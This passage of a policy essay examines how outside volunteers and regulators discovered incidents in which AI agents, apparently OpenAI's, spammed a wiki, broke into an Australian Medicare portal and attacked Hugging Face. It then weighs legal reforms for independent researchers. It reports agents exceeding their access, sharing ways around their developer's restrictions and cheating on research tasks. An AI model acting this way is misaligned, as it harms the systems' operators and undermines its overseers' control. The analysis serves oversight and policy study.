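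OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. Services Australia owned the portal and was entitled to examine the requests reaching it, but it seems to have learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours.

Outsiders came close to finding this incident. Before breaking into the Medicare portal, the agent had failed to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which also appears in the urlquery.net records. But those records date from 20 and 21 June, so they may show a separate attempt. Cable and colleagues also published their findings on the day of the prime minister's announcement, too late to warn anyone.

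An outsider couldn't lawfully have tested the portal for the flaw the agent used. Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, lists unauthorised access to restricted data and unauthorised modification of data among the offences that may apply to AI break-ins. Writing before the Medicare disclosure, the firm also expects that prosecutors could have trouble proving intent. A victim who sued could ask a court to make the company hand over documents, but the five volunteers would have no claim to bring because they weren't victims.

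### What OpenAI had to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. It sets no number of days. Nolan's article on the wiki gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents, but those limits are in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, a separate category.

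For general-purpose models, the deadlines are in a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm, for example to someone's health or property.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, so a deadline can't help before then. If the five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed the Australians. But it would have reported to the AI Office, and Services Australia might not have heard about it.

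It isn't clear that the AI Act covered any of the three incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights law, and a few thousand unwanted pages on a dormant wiki hardly meet that definition. The Act also generally excludes testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions, so a company could argue that it has no duty to report an unreleased model's behaviour during training. OpenAI did send the Commission a report about the wiki. The Commission confirmed this on 7 September but wouldn't say when the report had arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported before Reuters published.

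Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't have covered these events. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, is the best test of his claim. It requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. The definition mostly requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a danger such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

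One part of the definition doesn't require any harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A regulator could try to apply this part to the wiki, because its agents shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions, but the risk requirement would be hard to meet for agents cheating on research questions. Johnston therefore seems right about the wiki and Medicare. He is probably right about Hugging Face too, although an attack by hundreds of agents gives a regulator a stronger argument.

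The public might not have learned anything under either law, because both keep incident reports largely confidential. Ordinary data-breach laws apply to personal information, and mostly require the organisation that held the data to notify. According to the Australian prime minister, investigators don't believe the agent accessed any personal information.

American officials had to ask questions instead. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said OpenAI refused to answer. Alabama's attorney general used a subpoena, which a company can't simply ignore.

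### Why discovery took so long

The public learned of OpenAI's role 12 days after the Hugging Face attack began, compared with 103 days in the wiki case and 97 in the Medicare case. Three cases can't establish much, but the difference may be because Hugging Face noticed the attack itself, so the news didn't depend on OpenAI deciding to disclose it.

Legal limits are the least convincing explanation for these delays. The wiki's edits were public from the start, and Services Australia didn't need permission to check its own server. The law mainly affected how much outsiders could learn once they knew where to look. Even an illegal tap on OpenAI's connections might not have helped much, because the traffic was probably encrypted and classifiers for malicious agents raise many false alarms.

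However, people discovered all of these incidents, mostly by legal means, so the sample omits any that the law prevented people from finding. It also omits researchers who dropped a project after talking to a lawyer.

The lack of a vantage point explains more. Outsiders couldn't see the activity inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack or, as far as anyone has shown, the Medicare break-in. But the lack of a vantage point doesn't explain the wiki, which anyone with a browser could have read.

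Nobody who might have recognised AI agents was looking at the wiki. A moderator noticed the first posts by 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) describes a similar case at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In October the foundation announced that agents it believes OpenAI ran had edited its wikis and tried to exploit a note-taking tool, and that their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation was always entitled to examine its records, but it investigated only after learning that agents had affected other sites.

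The lack of a clear duty to disclose best explains the delays after OpenAI knew. At least 29 days passed between its internal record of the Medicare breach and its email. For the wiki, 75 days passed between the first visit from an OpenAI-related address and the Reuters story, although the insiders spoke only of weeks. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways. That fairly describes the law, but nothing prevented OpenAI from emailing the wiki's operator.

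For Medicare, lack of detection accounts for up to 54 of the 97 days, OpenAI's silence for at least 29, and the Australian government's own handling for the last 14. A strict reporting duty could have removed most of the second period but would not have shortened the first, which was the longest.

### An incident inside a state that denies it

Suppose a ministry outside the EU runs an AI agent on its own network. The agent corrupts tax records and knocks several public services offline. For two days it also scans random addresses and breaks into servers abroad. The government blames a power failure and denies using any AI agents. The five volunteers live in the EU, and they know an engineer at a telephone company in the ministry's country.

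Reporting duties are unlikely to help the volunteers. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for national security, and it may not apply to a foreign ministry running its own agent at home. If a company supplied the model, it might have to report the incident, but probably in confidence. The volunteers would therefore have to rely on the five sources of outside evidence. The table grades each source under EU law for the volunteers and under local law for the engineer.

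| Source | Volunteers in the EU | Engineer inside the state | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Lawful with conditions: read only what servers offer everyone | Unclear: depends on the local hacking law | When the ministry's public servers went offline |
| Capture at a link | Barred without users' consent or legal authority | Barred, unless the job allows it | Which foreign machines the ministry's network contacted |
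| Telescopes and honeypots | Lawful with conditions: public notice, limited storage | Unclear: secrecy law may cover the results | Scans and break-in attempts from the ministry's addresses |
| Public records | Lawful to read; conditions on storing personal data | Unclear: publishing may be riskier than reading | Messages the agent left on foreign websites |
| Operators' logs | Lawful with conditions from a foreign victim; generally barred from an internet provider | Barred if the logs are confidential or secret | Exact times, addresses and commands |

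The volunteers' grades don't protect them from the state's own law. Under a broad hacking statute, its prosecutors could treat even an ordinary scan as a crime. Many countries extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, so the volunteers may be safe at home but not if they travel. They may also learn little from scanning, because many of the networks that block scanners belong to governments.

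A telescope is harder for the state to block selectively because its owner only waits for packets to arrive. In early 2011, researchers could follow Egypt's internet shutdown in data from the San Diego telescope because the usual stray packets from Egyptian addresses largely disappeared. The same method could show when the ministry's network went down and whether neighbouring networks stayed up, which would help check the story about a power failure.

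The engineer could know much more but faces the greatest danger. The volunteers shouldn't ask for copies of the telephone company's traffic. Even if the engineer sends records unasked and the volunteers can legally publish them, the engineer could still go to prison.

The victims abroad are the best source of evidence. Each can search its own logs and give the volunteers the lines that show the attack. If companies in three countries independently recorded the same address using the same commands within an hour, the government couldn't easily dismiss the logs as forged. It could still claim that criminals had hijacked its computers. The wiki researchers could answer that kind of claim partly because OpenAI's staff visited a site that publishes its visitors' addresses. A ministry that wants to hide an incident would tell its staff to avoid such sites or to connect through somebody else's network.

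A victim's own government could investigate further. Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, helped to do this after the Medicare breach. A government could demand records from domestic providers and ask allies for theirs, but it might keep the results secret for diplomatic reasons.

If the agent had never left the ministry's network, the volunteers could show only that the servers went offline at 02:10 and came back two days later. They couldn't show whether an AI agent, a power failure or an official had shut them down.

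## Should independent observers get wider legal permission?

The five outside volunteers who traced OpenAI's agents in 2026 relied mostly on public pages, and the law kept them from going much further. Reformers in the United States, Britain and the EU have proposed several ways to give researchers more freedom. Those proposals were meant for people who look for security flaws, test AI models or study social media, so they may not help the volunteers.

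### A research exception to American wiretap law

In 2008 Burstein proposed that Congress add an exception for cybersecurity research to the federal laws on communications privacy. He argued that people who build attack detectors need large amounts of real traffic because simulated traffic is inadequate for some purposes. Anyone trying to recognise misbehaving AI agents has the same problem.

Burstein's legal argument starts from Congress's reasons for restricting interception. In 1968, and still in 1986, tapping a line was by far the easiest way to learn what a message said. Storage is now so cheap that police and private parties can often get the same message from a saved copy. He concludes that people's privacy interest lies in the contents of a message, not in how someone obtained it. He also thinks the Wiretap Act was aimed at people who eavesdrop to gather criminal evidence, embarrass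 somebody or satisfy their curiosity. Researchers, by contrast, mostly run software over the traffic and seldom read it.

This reasoning applies much better to a doctoral student testing a virus detector than to the volunteers, who want evidence of wrongdoing and would embarrass a company by publishing it.

Burstein cites American medical privacy law as an example of a law with an exception for research, and an exception for traffic monitoring might have similar conditions. Under the medical law, a review board can let a hospital release records without patients' consent on much the same grounds as under the Common Rule, if the researchers will also protect identifying details and destroy them when they can. A similar rule for traffic would allow but not require an internet provider to share recordings. The volunteers would still have to find a board willing to review their plan.

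### Britain's planned defence for scanning

In the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the laws it plans to pass, the British government promised to amend the Computer Misuse Act to give some researchers a legal defence. CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act* called this a turning point, but said the reform's success would depend on whether the defence covered threat intelligence as well as vulnerability research. Threat intelligence, the study of attackers and their methods, is the existing profession closest to the volunteers' work.

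The plan appears to fail that test. According to people briefed on it, whom The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cites, the defence would have these limits:

- It covers only scanning of internet-facing systems.
- Researchers must stop as soon as they find a vulnerability, so they can't confirm that it is real.
- They must do the work themselves and can't direct anyone else to do it.
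- They must be British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people currently hold.

Those 300 are about 0.4% of the sector's workforce. Nobody has said whether a scan by a researcher's AI agent would count as the researcher's own work. The defence would also do little to protect observers who only read what servers offer to every visitor, because they already face little risk of prosecution.

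A narrow statutory defence would be better than the informal assurances researchers get now. One researcher told a senior police officer that they had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest.

In July 2026, the CyberUp Campaign still expected the Computer Misuse Act reform to come in a forthcoming National Security Bill (*Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*). That bill is separate from the UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* (2026), introduced in June, which deals with bodies involved in foreign threats. The government says it is still refining the defence.

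### An independent board to approve scans

Hantke and colleagues propose that researchers register large scans for security flaws with a trusted third-party board before starting them. They would submit their question, expected results and method, and explain why a less risky method wouldn't work. Ethics reviewers, ideally with legal advisers, would weigh the harms and benefits. The board would assign time slots, so that several teams don't test the same servers at once, and publish a list of current scans with their source addresses and a contact.

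Approval would give researchers evidence of their intentions, which matters for offences such as computer sabotage in Germany, but it wouldn't make a scan legal. One legal scholar pointed out that it wouldn't prevent civil lawsuits, and the practising lawyers thought the law would have to change substantially for approval to have a real legal effect.

Most operators liked the idea of registration. With it, the number at least somewhat comfortable with academic scans rose from 68 to 85 of the 119 surveyed, and the number uncomfortable fell from 39 to 15. The same people answered both questions in one sitting, after reading about five risky scans, so the proposal may have looked more attractive by comparison. Some operators became less comfortable because they saw no point in restricting researchers when attackers scan anyway.

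The operators also rated how competent different organizations would be to run the board, on a scale from 1 (incompetent) to 5 (competent). Charities and groups of well-meaning hackers averaged 4.15, academic institutions 3.79, and government agencies 2.78. Several legal experts had suggested that Germany's federal cybersecurity office run the board, but the interviewed operators expected a government agency to cause bureaucratic delays, and conference ethics reviewers doubted that a national body should oversee worldwide scans.

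### Safe harbours for testing AI models

A safe harbour is a promise not to sue or prosecute people who meet stated conditions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that AI companies make this promise to people who test their models in good faith, including by red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), even if the results expose the company to criticism. In return, researchers would protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

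Companies have been slow to grant this permission. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found no major AI developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects organisations with hackers who report flaws, launched a standard promise of protection for companies to adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026).

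Others would prefer legal protection. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for Congress to protect independent AI safety research. The US Copyright Office, which can recommend exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks, didn't support one for this research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that researchers who break digital locks for non-security purposes probably still violate the ban.

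These safe harbours cover very little network measurement. A company can authorise people to test its own model, but not to tap an internet provider's cable or enter a server that its agent has hijacked. The volunteers could use a safe harbour to test whether a released model tends to leave messages on old wikis. If it does, a suspicion about the company's agents would be more plausible, but the test wouldn't show that a particular incident happened.

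### Vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does something none of the other proposals would: it can force a company to share data. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers can ask for internal data to study systemic risks, such as threats to public security or elections. They must:

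1. belong to a research organisation, such as a university;
2. be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding;
3. show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
4. request only what the research needs;
5. publish their results free of charge.

When a researcher requests data from a platform, a regulator in the country where the platform is established decides whether to approve the request. The platform can then ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it has to suggest an alternative. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. A separate provision gives some researchers outside universities access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

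Wikipedia is among the covered platforms, so a university team could already try to request records of AI agents' activity there. Internet providers and cloud companies aren't covered for the traffic they carry or the servers they rent out. If legislators extended the model to them, a vetted researcher might search flow records inside the provider's own secure system without taking a copy. The EU would also have to amend the ePrivacy Directive, which keeps outsiders away from traffic records. Even then, approval can take months, and many providers would have erased the relevant records by the time it was granted.

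### The case for leaving the law alone

Sicker, Ohm and Grunwald, who found no research exception in American monitoring law in 2007, didn't think Congress needed to create one. In Burstein's summary of their view, the statutes are too vague to settle whether many recordings are legal, but reform is probably unnecessary and unlikely to make the law much clearer. A new exception would need its own definitions of "research" and "security", and courts might spend years interpreting them. Burstein says few research activities are flatly prohibited. If uncertainty is the main obstacle, researchers may gain more from a good lawyer and a cooperative network operator than from a new statute. The 2026 cases support this view, since volunteers found agents on many websites without any new permission. The argument is less convincing in the EU, where the law quite clearly bars outsiders from recording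 other people's traffic.

The privacy objection is that data collected for one purpose may later be used for another. Boston College recorded interviews with former Northern Irish paramilitaries who believed the recordings would stay sealed until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors, acting on a British request, subpoenaed recordings for a murder investigation, and courts made the college hand some of them over. Singapore's government said it would use data from its Covid-19 tracing app only for tracing, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain it too. Many more people, including divorce lawyers and intelligence agencies, would want a recording of 20,000 customers' traffic. Congress could shield it from court orders, as it already does for some sensitive health research. But a strict shield could prevent a victim from using the recording as evidence against an AI company.

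The British government worries that a broad defence would give malicious actors legal cover, according to The Record. Criminals can pass as researchers, sometimes with their victim's help. In 2016 two hackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its reward programme for security researchers and had them sign false statements that they hadn't taken any data, which helped it hide the breach for a year. British companies reply that no country with more permissive laws has reported that those laws made it harder to prosecute cybercriminals. Their record is reassuring about protecting people who report flaws, but not about letting volunteers record strangers' traffic, which those countries haven't tried.

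Operators also have a right to decide what happens on their own equipment. Nearly all the operators Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted researchers to ask for consent or at least warn them. One would have used the warning to tell customers to expect errors. Another objected that if a test exposed users' data, he would have to report the leak to the data protection authority. A permission to share records voluntarily, like Burstein's, respects operators' right to decide. A defence for unwanted scans weakens that right, and compulsory access removes most of it. Under every scheme except a consent requirement, customers have even less say than the operator.

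### Who counts, and what they may see

Much of the disagreement is about who should qualify as a researcher. The British plan relies on nationality and accreditation, while Article 40 relies on membership of a research organisation. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, told The Record that rules based on professional status "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Belgian and Portuguese laws largely protect anyone who behaves in a certain way, whatever their status. Under that approach the volunteers could qualify, but so could an attacker who behaved like a researcher until the last step of the attack.

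Whether independent observers should get wider permission probably depends on what it would allow them to do. Reading a server's public greeting does little harm, so permission for it can depend on the conduct alone and not on who the observer is. Someone who receives a provider's customer records can do lasting damage by leaking them, so it is reasonable to require the backing of an institution that customers can hold responsible. An institution could sponsor volunteers and take responsibility for them, much as a newspaper does for a freelance journalist.

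The sides also disagree about whether traffic data is less sensitive than content. Burstein argues that carefully anonymised traffic records reveal far less than companies learn from their own customers' data, but that comparison sets a low standard. For *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell collected call and text records from over 800 volunteers. From the numbers called, they could infer that one volunteer had a heart condition and another owned a semi-automatic rifle.

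Investigators of an AI incident may need only a narrow legal exception, even if this argument stays unresolved. Once a victim has linked a server to an attack, investigators mainly need to know which other machines contacted it. A law could allow providers to share flow records for that server's address from a few days before the attack to a few days after, with their own customers' addresses replaced by codes. This would expose far fewer people than a general exception for traffic data, but it wouldn't help anyone find the first sign of an attack.

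### When the state is hiding the incident

All these proposals require someone to decide whether an observer qualifies. This matters most if that person works for the government that is hiding the incident.

| Proposal | Who decides | If that country's government is hiding the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Research exception | A review board and the network operator, if it follows the medical model | Works without official approval, but prosecutors could subpoena the records |
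| British defence | An accrediting body, then a court | Could protect an accredited scanner in court, but not from investigation |
| Scan registration | A board independent of governments | The board can approve the scan but can't prevent prosecution |
| AI safe harbour | The AI company | No help, because a company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors |
| Vetted access | A national regulator | Weak if the regulator and the records are in that country |

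The research exception does best on this test, though public universities and providers with government contracts might hesitate to use it. A prosecutor could also apply the fraud laws that worried Xiao and colleagues to an observer who had used a false name.

The British reform might even leave observers worse off. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) describes another part of the reform, cybercrime risk orders, which would let the authorities restrict what suspected hackers do before there is enough evidence to prosecute them. Police want the orders for people like the two young men who attacked London's transport authority in 2024. But a government could also try to use one to stop an embarrassing investigation, and an investigator who breached it could go to prison.

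With an independent scan board, volunteers would not need official approval, but a government or company could use the board's public list to find out which addresses to block. To prevent this, the board could publish only a hash of the plan before the scan. Afterward, the volunteers would release the plan, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that they had written it beforehand. Until then, an operator who looked up the scan would learn that the board had approved it and whom to contact, but not what the volunteers were looking for. Operators would get less information than Hantke and colleagues intended, so the board should allow this delay only for harmless scans.

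Article 40 partly protects researchers from obstruction by their own governments, though its drafters may not have intended this. Many large platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so an Irish regulator would usually decide whether a French researcher could see data about an incident that the French government was hiding. This protection would mostly disappear if the EU extended the model to internet providers, because a French provider would answer to a French regulator. Legislators could restore it by letting applicants choose a regulator in another member state. A government could still try to block access by claiming that the records concerned national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state.
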